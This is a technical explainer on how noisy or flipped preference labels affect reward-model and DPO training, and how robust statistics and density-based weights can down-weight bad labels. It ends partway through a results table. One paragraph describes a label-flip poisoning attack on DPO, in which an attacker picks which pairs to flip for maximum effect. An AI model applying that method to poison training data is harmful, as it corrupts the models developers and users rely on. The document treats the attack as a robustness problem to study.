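# Density-based weighting of noisy preference labels in reward-model training

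## How reward models learn from pairwise labels, and how the labels go wrong

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers train it on human choices between two responses, so that the responses people prefer score higher, and then use the scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the recorded choices are wrong, because annotators tire, misread, guess or occasionally cheat, and because software has bugs. Statisticians have long dealt with bad observations by giving suspect ones less weight in the fit. Density-based weighting does this by giving less weight to observations that few others resemble.

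An unusual label can still be correct. It may reflect the preference of someone with unusual tastes, or a preference that nearly everyone shares on an unusual prompt, and some of the prompts that matter most for safety are rare. Whether a weighting scheme can separate these labels from mistakes depends on how labels enter training.

### From a choice to a score

The unit of data is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label saying which response the annotator preferred. Write $y_w$ for the response labelled as preferred and $y_l$ for the other. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores turn into choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

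$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score on a prompt changes nothing and a score of 3 means little by itself. The difference $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the margin. It is positive when the model ranks the pair as the label does. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

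$$L = -\log \sigma(m),$$

which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg. One response gives a time and the other is off topic, and the half-trained model scores them 1.5 and 0.3. If the label favours the useful answer, the margin $m$ is 1.2, the predicted probability of that label is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the annotator clicks the wrong button, the result is a flipped label, one that names the response the annotator did not prefer. The margin becomes −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label moves the scores. Its size is $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.23 for the correct label and 0.77 for the flipped one, so the flipped label moves the scores more than three times as strongly. If the margin under the correct label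 were 4, the ratio would be about 55.

Many of the experiments on noisy preferences never train a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the usual RLHF objective: maximise reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best language model under that objective has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

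$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. The remaining implicit score measures how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model. DPO puts this score into the same loss, so a flipped label changes the loss in the same way. However, DPO trains a language model (a "policy"), which researchers usually judge by win rate, the share of prompts on which its responses beat a baseline's. A finding about one kind of training may therefore not hold for the other.

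### Six ways to get a misleading label

The simplest error is a random flip, where every label has the same chance of being reversed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) simulates it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability. Many robustness experiments use random flips, probably because they are easy to produce.

Real mistakes are likelier on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat annotation as two steps. A person forms a preference as Bradley-Terry describes, and then something external, such as distraction or tampering, reverses the label with a probability $\varepsilon$ that varies from pair to pair. If $p$ is the true chance of a given label, the chance of recording it is

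$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

They estimate $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the responses, the scores, and how improbable the text is under a language model (a stand-in for how hard it is to read). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), which trains variants of DPO, simulates a similar pattern by flipping labels more often when the two scores are closer.

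When two responses have similar scores, Bradley-Terry predicts that an annotator will pick the lower-scoring one almost half the time, so that choice is not an error under the model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, nonetheless count any label that contradicts the ranking of a trusted "gold" reward model as noise. Under the settings they report for their simulated annotators, 20 to 25% of labels on Reddit summaries and 25 to 30% on helpfulness dialogues would count as noise even if the annotator followed Bradley-Terry exactly on the gold scores. If the gold scores are on roughly the right scale, a good part of the noise reported in this literature comes from legitimate choices between responses with similar scores.

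The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, and annotation of text quality usually doesn't allow one either, as Gao and colleagues note. An annotator who finds two responses equal has to pick one, and the recorded label looks the same as one from a strong preference. Some datasets avoid this with a graded scale, such as HelpSteer2's seven levels with "about equal" in the middle. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on HelpSteer2 by learning the reward margin at which each level begins.

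Annotators sometimes give a rating when they have no preference. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in PRISM, a dataset where people rate responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team found 44 cases in which a person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions are not evidence about ratings in general.

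*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied the same problem by deceiving crowdworkers. Fifty workers chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified some of their choices. On four trials per worker, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and in 42 cases their written reason drew on the substituted text. In another 69 cases, the reason still matched the original choice, which weakens the evidence that workers had no real preference.

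Planted labels differ from other label errors because an attacker can choose which pairs to flip, up to a limited number. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that in DPO, a flip only changes the sign of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The possible effect of flipping any pair can therefore be computed in advance as $\beta$ times the length of that difference. An attacker who knows this can skip pairs where a flip would hardly matter.

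Finally, labels can conflict because people genuinely disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may value a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and that a cautious answer may suit a medical question but irritate in casual chat. A genuine preference that differs from the usual one is a minority preference if few people hold it or it arises on few prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues add that annotators may read the question differently, with "helpful" meaning informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and with each labeling consistently. In a dataset of pairwise choices, any of these causes can have the same result, a label that favors the response the model scores lower.

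### How many labels are wrong

The contamination rate is the share of labels in a dataset that are corrupted. It includes flipped and planted labels but not minority preferences. Answers given without a preference count partly, because a coin toss picks the better response half the time. By the formula above, replacing 20% of labels with coin tosses has the same effect on the recorded odds as flipping 10%.

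Published estimates of label noise vary widely. Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work and put the usual range at 20 to 40%, with 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 20% for most real annotation noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, to compare five public datasets.

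| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The table shows labels that a detector flagged, and nobody confirmed that they were errors. There is also good reason not to read the bottom two rows as contamination rates. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the detector evaluated responses one at a time. A response in that dataset is labeled "rejected" because its partner was better, but it may still be good. A detector that doesn't compare the two will tend to contradict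 such labels. The three datasets with low figures all come with ratings of individual responses, which avoid this problem.

The 48% figure for SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, also fails a simple check. If 48% of the labels were flipped at random, no model could agree with much more than half of them, but Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagrees with only 26.3%.

Estimates of label noise depend on the detector, even for a single dataset. Cleanlab flagged 6.09% of UltraFeedback, while an independent reward model in *PLC-DPO* (2026) disagreed with the labels on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Neither figure is the true error rate. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback also once had a scoring bug, which was found only by manual inspection, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

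### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Because nobody knows the true contamination rate, experimenters add a known amount of label noise. Wu swapped the labels on a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and trained reward models on each version with the Bradley-Terry loss. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, trained from five random seeds per condition, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, trained from three. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

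The average margin on the test pairs fell steadily as more labels were swapped. According to a fitted curve, it halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response scores higher, fell much less. It dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where DeBERTa's accuracy was at chance.

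The reason is visible in the formula for $\tilde p$, which rearranges to

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Random flips pull every probability toward one half, but none crosses it if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With 20% of labels flipped, the egg pair's probability falls from 0.77 to 0.66 and its margin from 1.2 to 0.67. The useful answer still ranks higher, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. Wu's predictions follow this pattern. Confident correct rankings fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at 50% corruption, while confident wrong ones did not increase.

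Wu calls the accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is a little generous. A loss of 4.5 of the 17.4 points above chance is about a quarter of what the model had learned by that measure. But a drop of 0.9 points would probably pass any routine check.

The halving points also refer to corruption added on top of the noise already in the labels. Wu estimates that existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10 to 15%, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. The estimate looks low. If both groups err independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25% for each, including close calls.

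Shen and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024, on four datasets and with reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95% of their peak accuracy, and their probabilities clustered around one half. Calibration improved; on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

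To test whether a smaller margin matters when the ranking mostly survives, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each corrupted reward model select the response it scored highest, and scored that response with the model trained on unswapped labels. As corruption rose, the benefit of selection fell from 0.335 to roughly zero at 50% corruption. But the scores that every corrupted model gave its own selections kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

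Gao and colleagues measured the effect of label noise on DPO policies, which are trained without a separate reward model. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

Which labels are wrong may also matter. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the highest margins (easy) or those with the lowest (hard). In both architectures, swapping the easy pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the hard ones nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the hard swap reversed the clean model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the easy swap and 44% for randomly swapping half of all labels.

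The loss would suggest the opposite, since the label on a close pair is nearly random and reversing it should do little harm. Wu attributes the result to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of the learning signal. Gao and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between noise concentrated on close pairs and noise spread evenly. The two results can both be right, because Gao and colleagues trained DPO policies and reversed only some of the close pairs, while Wu reversed all of them. Wu's finding rests on one dataset and one corruption rate, and it needs to be replicated before anyone builds a weighting scheme on it.

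In one test, replacing half of the training labels with random ones reduced a reward model's accuracy much less on safety than on reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2's graded labels, after replacing a share of them with random draws from the seven levels. On the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known better responses, accuracy was 0.897 with clean labels, 0.885 with 25% replaced, 0.878 with 50%, 0.743 with 75% and 0.480 with 100%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619 with 50% replaced. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal.

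The percentages make the model look somewhat more robust to noise than it is. Three of the seven levels a replacement label can take lie on the original side, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences. The noise was also spread evenly across prompts and in both directions, and errors from careless annotators may not be. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones.

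## Down-weighting outliers by their residuals

A flipped label moves a reward model's scores more strongly than a correct one does. The problem is worse in ordinary regression, where the effect of a bad value has no upper limit. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed how badly some standard methods perform when data depart only slightly from their assumptions (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). Much of robust statistics grew out of attempts to fix this sensitivity.

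Suppose five measurements of one quantity are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0. The first four are close together, and the fifth is probably a mistake. Least squares chooses the estimate that minimises the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction. For a single quantity, this estimate is the mean, 3.42, which is more than one unit away from every measurement. If the last value were 900, the mean would be 181.62. The slope of the squared loss is proportional to the residual, so values further from the estimate have more influence on it.

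The median of the five is 2.1, whether the last value is 9 or 900. But when the data are clean, the median is less precise than the mean. With normally distributed errors and a large sample, its variance is about 57% higher. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a family of estimators that compromise between the mean and the median in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted in 1992).

### From a loss to a weight

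Huber's compromises are M-estimators, which replace the square with a loss that grows more slowly. In a regression with features $x_i$ and residuals $r_i$, an M-estimator minimises

$$\sum_i \rho\!\left(\frac{r_i}{s}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the loss and $s$ is the scale, an estimate of how large an ordinary residual is. The derivative $\psi = \rho'$ measures how hard an observation pulls on the fit. At the minimum the pulls balance, so $\sum_i \psi(r_i/s)\,x_i = 0$. Now write $u = r/s$ and define a weight $w(u) = \psi(u)/u$. The same condition becomes $\sum_i w_i r_i x_i = 0$, which is the condition for a least-squares fit in which observation $i$ has weight $w_i$. Choosing a loss therefore amounts to choosing a weighting scheme. The squared loss $u^2/2$ gives every observation a weight of one.

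Huber's loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & |u| \le c \\ c|u| - \tfrac12 c^2 & |u| > c \end{cases} \qquad\quad w(u) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{|u|}\right).$$

Beyond the cutoff $c$ the pull stays constant, and the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. Tukey's biweight, also called the bisquare, goes further. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, give its loss as

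$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^2}{2} - \dfrac{u^4}{2c^2} + \dfrac{u^6}{6c^4} & |u| \le c \\[2mm] \dfrac{c^2}{6} & |u| > c. \end{cases}$$

Up to the cutoff $c$, the biweight loss has derivative $u\,(1-(u/c)^2)^2$, and dividing by $u$ gives the weight $(1-(u/c)^2)^2$. Beyond the cutoff, both are zero. The usual constants are 1.345 for Huber's loss and 4.685 for the biweight. Each gives an estimate whose variance is about 5% above that of least squares when the errors are normal.

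A smaller cutoff may be better when the data are worse. Huber proved that his loss has the lowest worst-case variance when a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise normal data comes from some unknown symmetric distribution. The formula that Loh (2025) derives in *Short course on robust statistics* puts the best cutoff at about 1.40 for 5% contamination and 0.86 for 20%. For preference labels the contamination rate is unknown, so the theory can't determine the right cutoff.

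### Reweighting step by step

The weights depend on the residuals, which depend on the fit, which in turn depends on the weights. Iteratively reweighted least squares therefore starts from some fit, computes the residuals, divides them by the scale, converts them into weights, and fits again with those weights, repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing.

For the five measurements, start from the median, 2.1. The usual scale is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the residuals from their own median. Here the distances are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 6.9, and their median is 0.1. Dividing by 0.6745 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normal data, which gives $s = 0.148$. The weights after one step are:

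| Value | Residual divided by scale | Huber weight ($c$ = 1.345) | Biweight weight ($c$ = 4.685) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −2.02 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | −0.67 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 9.0 | 46.5 | 0.03 | 0 |

The average with biweight weights is 2.04. Further rounds bring it to 2.03, close to the four good measurements' average of 2.025. Huber's loss leaves the estimate at 2.10. The bad value has a weight of only 0.03, but its residual is 6.9, so it still pulls on the estimate with the maximum force the loss allows. In this sample, that pull happens to cancel the pull from the measurement of 1.8 on the other side.

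The outlier stands out here largely because the MAD measures the spread. The outlier inflates the standard deviation of the five values to 3.12, so 9.0 lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. No value in a sample of five can lie further out than $4/\sqrt5 = 1.79$ standard deviations, so the common rule of flagging anything beyond 2.5 could never flag it. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) has a similar example in which someone records a length of 6.31 as 63.1. The classical score of the misrecorded value is also 1.79, while its score based on the median and the MAD is 1,277.5.

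The scale also has to be computed from the residuals. In *Weighted least squares regression with the best robustness and high computability*, Zuo and Zuo (2023) propose a smooth weight that equals one up to a cutoff and then falls exponentially. They divide each squared residual by the median of the squared observations. The resulting weights change when every observation shifts, although Zuo and Zuo state that they do not. With the suggested cutoff of 10, adding 100 to all five measurements makes every weight one, so the estimate is the plain mean again.

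The procedure is the same in a regression with features, except that each round solves a weighted regression instead of taking a weighted average. The statistics lesson *Influential points* simulates 100 points around a line with slope 2 and adds one point far to the right and far below the line. Ordinary least squares estimates a slope of 1.47. Biweight reweighting starts from that fit and reaches 2.20 after ten rounds. One bad point in 101 evidently did not distort the starting fit too much for reweighting to recover, but a larger group can.

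### How far bad values can move an estimate

Frank Hampel developed a way of measuring the effect of a single bad value in a 1968 thesis. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let $T(F)$ be the estimate for data with distribution $F$, and replace a tiny share $\epsilon$ of the data with copies of one value $z$. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

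$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_z$ puts all its mass at $z$. For the mean this is $z$ minus the mean, which has no limit. For an M-estimator of a single quantity it is proportional to $\psi$, so a plot of $\psi$ shows how much influence a value has at each distance.

Huber's loss has a bounded influence function, which rises to a maximum and stays there. The biweight's influence function is also bounded, but it is redescending, meaning that it falls back to zero as an outlier becomes more extreme. With the usual constant, it peaks at a residual of about 2.1 scale units and reaches zero at 4.685. The value 1.8 in the sample sits almost exactly at the peak, so it moves the estimate nearly as much as any single value could, even though its weight is reduced.

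Statisticians disagree about how fast the influence should fall. The variance of an M-estimator is $E[\psi^2]/(E[\psi'])^2$ for symmetric errors, and wherever $\psi$ falls, $\psi'$ is negative, which shrinks the denominator and raises the variance. Huber objected that the biweight falls too steeply and attributed its popularity to its looking smoother and simpler than Hampel's earlier function, though he conceded that users might not notice the flaw. Hampel's function gives residuals full weight up to $a$, holds their influence constant from $a$ to $b$, and then lowers it linearly to zero at $r$. Its merits depend on these cutoffs. *Multivariate Constrained Robust M-Regression for Shaping Forward Curves in Electricity Markets* (2018) recommends the 95%, 97.5% and 99% points of the normal distribution. With those cutoffs, the influence falls with a slope of −4.5, compared with −0.8 at the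 biweight's steepest point, so the problem Huber saw in the biweight is several times worse.

The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, while the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ values, because one bad value is enough, and about 50% for the median. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) showed that M-estimators of a single quantity also reach 50% if $\psi$ is bounded and never decreases. Redescending estimators with a bounded loss, such as the biweight, typically have a slightly lower breakdown point.

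With a breakdown point of 50%, an estimate's error stays finite as long as fewer than half the values are bad, but it can still be large. If the bad values all lie on one side of normally distributed data, they shift the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. Loh proves that no estimator that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case error.

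Collecting more data doesn't help either. Suppose the good values come from one of two normal distributions whose means differ by about $\varepsilon$ standard deviations. Someone who controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data can add values that make the two cases look identical, and then no method can tell which mean is right. The added values needn't be extreme, so many would have ordinary residuals.

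Stronger protection against outliers also tends to reduce statistical efficiency. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses*, construct losses that redescend strongly at $q=1$ and approach least squares as $q$ grows. For fixed coefficients, their default scale estimate can grow without bound once the share of extreme residuals reaches $1/(2q)$, which falls from one half at $q=1$ to one tenth at $q=5$. They choose $q$ from the data. Huber thought that insisting on a breakdown point near 50% without further thought was as foolish as accepting one below 5%.

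### Why the starting fit matters

Huber's loss is convex, so for a given scale every starting point leads to the same minimum, but with a redescending loss the result can depend on the starting point. If the biweight starts at 9.0 instead of at the median, with the same scale, the other four values are more than 40 scale units away and get zero weight, while 9.0 has weight one. The weighted average is then 9.0, and the procedure stops. This solution is much worse, with a total loss of 14.6 compared with 5.5 at 2.03, but the procedure doesn't compare the two. Starting from the mean also fails, because all five values lie more than eight scale units from 3.42, so every weight is zero and the next average is undefined.

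Trying every plausible starting value is easy with five numbers but not in a regression with many coefficients. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) treats dependence on the starting value as the main difficulty with these estimators. Its remedy begins with a mixture model of good data and outliers, then gradually sharpens the weights as a "temperature" parameter falls.

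The more common remedy is the MM-estimator, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987. It takes an initial fit that resists outliers, computes a robust scale from that fit's residuals, and then improves efficiency by minimising a redescending loss with the scale held constant. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) notes that the final estimator has the highest possible breakdown point if the initial fit does. A scheme that takes its first residuals from an ordinary fit to the noisy data lacks this guarantee.

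### Outliers that fit well

In regression, an observation can also be unusual because its features lie far from the others. Such an observation is called a leverage point, and a small tilt of the fitted line changes its residual a great deal. Loh shows that the influence function of a regression M-estimator is a product of two factors, one that depends on the residual through $\psi$ and one that depends on the position of the features. Bounding $\psi$ limits only the first factor. The high breakdown point for a single quantity therefore doesn't carry over to regression. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) also points out this difference. Least absolute deviations, the regression version of the median, has a breakdown point of $1/n$.

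Redescending losses only partly protect against leverage points. *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) says the biweight protects against them, while Miao and colleagues warn that a redescending loss alone doesn't bound the influence of arbitrary leverage points. Both are right, because a leverage point far from the fitted line has no influence under the biweight, but one whose residual falls inside the cutoff keeps its weight, and its influence grows as its features get farther from those of the other points.

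One remedy is to make the weight depend on position as well as on the residual, and weights from an estimated density can serve the same purpose. But leverage points are often valuable. Hubert and colleagues distinguish bad leverage points, which deviate from the majority's pattern, from good ones, which lie at unusual positions but follow that pattern. Good leverage points make the fit more accurate, and a weight based on position alone discards much of their information.

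The Hampel–Krasker estimator, which Loh describes as optimal under certain symmetry conditions, in effect applies Huber's loss with a cutoff that shrinks as the features become more unusual. A good leverage point with a small enough residual still keeps its full weight. But if the features describe prompts, a correct label on a rare prompt starts to lose weight at a smaller residual than the same label on a common one.

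Several bad leverage points together can go undetected. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their surface temperature. Most of the stars follow a band that slopes upward, but four giant stars lie far from it and pull the least-squares line into a downward slope. The giants' residuals are then no larger than those of some ordinary stars, so weights computed from these residuals would not remove the giants' influence. This effect, in which a group of outliers pulls the fit close to itself, is called masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when the distorted fit makes good observations look like outliers.

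Least trimmed squares avoids the problem in this case. It searches for the line that minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, counting half of the data or a larger chosen share and ignoring the rest. The resulting line follows the main band, and the four giants stand out clearly.

Masking also occurs in data with no response variable. Hubert and colleagues describe 677 metal parts from a new production line, with nine measurements of each. Distances from the ordinary mean, scaled by the ordinary covariance, showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances from a robust centre showed that something had gone wrong with a whole run of parts, from about number 491 to 565.

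### The majority decides

Each of these methods assumes that the majority pattern is correct. This is also why breakdown points stop at 50%, since past that share the bad data can set the majority pattern. If 8.8, 8.9, 9.1 and 9.2 are added to the five measurements, the median becomes 8.8, and one biweight step gives zero weight to 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and produces an estimate of 9.0. If the four low values were the accurate ones, the procedure has discarded all the good data and kept five bad values with small residuals.

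The majority and the minority can also both be correct. The four giant stars are accurate observations of a different kind of star. In a survey of 132,402 celestial objects that Hubert and colleagues discuss, robust distances separated a large group from a smaller, more distant one. Astronomers found that the large group was mainly stars and the smaller one mainly galaxies. An estimator that gave the smaller group zero weight would describe the stars well but omit the galaxies. Residuals can't distinguish this case from the faulty metal parts, because in both a compact group lies far from the majority, so people had to look into where the observations came from.

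Rousseeuw and Hubert treat a flagged point as the start of an analysis. Tukey advised routinely running classical and robust methods side by side and thinking hard when they disagree. A training procedure that converts each residual directly into a weight leaves out this further analysis.

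## Weights computed from an estimated density

A residual does not measure how many other observations lie nearby, but an estimated density does. Ordinary methods missed the giant stars and the faulty metal parts because they occurred in groups. A density weight is a training weight computed from an estimated density. Statisticians have used such estimates in nearly opposite ways. A recent form of robust regression gives little weight to responses that are rare among similar cases, while weighted likelihood, an older method, gives little weight to values that are more common than a model predicts. A tight group of bad observations can therefore keep substantial weight under the first method and almost none under the second.

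### Estimating a density

A kernel density estimate places a smooth bump on each observation and averages the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the formula for $n$ observations $X_i$ of $d$ numbers each:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ sets the shape of the bump, usually a normal curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. Where many observations lie close together, their bumps overlap and the estimate is high. Chen notes that the shape of the kernel makes very little difference. The bandwidth strongly affects the estimate, because a value that is too small makes it jagged and one that is too large blurs real peaks together.

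For the same five measurements, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0, normal bumps with a bandwidth of 0.2 give estimated densities of 0.82, 1.23, 1.23, 1.05 and 0.40. Weighting the measurements by these densities gives an average of 2.62, which is better than the plain mean of 3.42 but still well above the four good values. Although no other measurement lies near the outlier, it keeps a third of the weight of a central value because the density estimate includes its own bump. Leaving out each measurement's own bump reduces the outlier's weight to zero and the average to 2.05.

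At a bandwidth of 0.01 the bumps don't overlap, so all five densities are equal. At a bandwidth of 100 the bumps are so wide that the densities are nearly equal again. In both cases the average returns to 3.42, so density weights help only at bandwidths in between.

### Three densities in one regression

A regression offers several densities to choose from. Consider a model that predicts house prices from size and location. The density of the features measures how common such houses are. The density of the residuals measures how common a prediction error of a given size is across all houses. The conditional density of the response measures how common a given price is among similar houses. (If the response has only two possible values, the conditional density is just a probability.)

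A castle that sells at the usual price for castles is a good leverage point. Its feature density is low, but its residual and conditional density can both be ordinary. A one-room flat recorded at a castle's price has common features but a very low conditional density. Weighting by feature density would keep the flat and discard the castle.

The residual density and the conditional density agree if errors have the same spread everywhere, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 for one group of houses and 0.5 for another. A residual of 2 then has a conditional density of 0.12 in the first group and 0.0003 in the second, while a residual of 0 has a density of 0.20 in the first and 0.80 in the second. Raw conditional densities therefore give less weight to cases where responses naturally vary more, even when nothing is wrong with them.

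Some methods combine these densities or don't specify which one they mean. Multiplying the feature density by the conditional density gives the joint density, which is low for both the flat and the castle. *Kernel Density Estimated Linear Regression* (Kalpavruksha, Kalpavruksha and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to points in dense regions and less to "sparse or noisy points". It reports lower errors than ordinary regression on housing data with added outliers, but sparse points are not necessarily noisy, as the example of a correctly priced castle shows.

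Rarity can also be a reason to give an observation more weight, as in imbalanced regression, which aims to predict unusual values well. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) describes DenseWeight, which estimates the density of the response over the whole dataset, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and inverts it. Rare responses then get more weight, and a tuning parameter controls how much more. A price mistyped as a billion would therefore gain weight. *DADIR* (2026) adds that cases with similar responses can have quite different features, so a density computed from the response alone may be insufficient.

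### Local regression with density weights

*Robust Local Polynomial Regression with Similarity Kernels* (Shulman, 2025) uses the conditional density. It builds on local regression, which predicts the response at each point $x$ by fitting a line or another low-degree polynomial to the $N$ nearest observations and evaluating it at $x$. The fit uses weighted least squares, with a distance kernel $K_1$ that gives nearer observations more weight. LOWESS is the classic version of local regression, and its robust variant adds several rounds of biweight reweighting.

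Shulman multiplies the distance weight by an estimated conditional density. With one feature and a polynomial of degree $p$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(Y_i - \sum_{j=0}^{p} \beta_j (X_i - x)^j\Big)^2 \, K_1(x - X_i)\, \hat f(Y_i \mid X_i).$$

The general formulation compares each neighbour with the target point, so it also contains the conditional density of the response at $x$, which is not yet known. This factor is the same for every neighbour, so it can be dropped without changing the location of the minimum. The weights do not depend on residuals, so one weighted fit is enough, and there is no initial fit whose errors could affect the result.

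The conditional density comes from two kernel estimates, the joint density divided by the feature density. If both use the same kernel $K_x$ for the features, and $K_y$ is the bump for the response, with its bandwidth included, the result is

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_\ell K_x(x - X_\ell)\, K_y(y - Y_\ell)}{\sum_\ell K_x(x - X_\ell)}.$$

This conditional density estimate is an average of bump heights in which observations with similar features count most. If a castle has no other castles nearby, only its own bump counts, and that bump is highest at the castle's own price. The castle therefore gets the largest possible density weight, whether its price is correct or mistyped. Leaving out its own bump doesn't help, because then nothing remains to average. A conditional density can avoid the penalty that a feature density would impose on a rare case, but it can't distinguish a right response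 from a wrong one without similar cases.

Shulman compared the method with both versions of LOWESS on a public dataset of appliance energy use in one house. Each observation had eight features, and each of five random splits had 15,788 training and 3,947 test observations.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted | 74.9 | 37.0 | 12.9 |
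| LOWESS | 75.1 | 37.5 | 13.4 |
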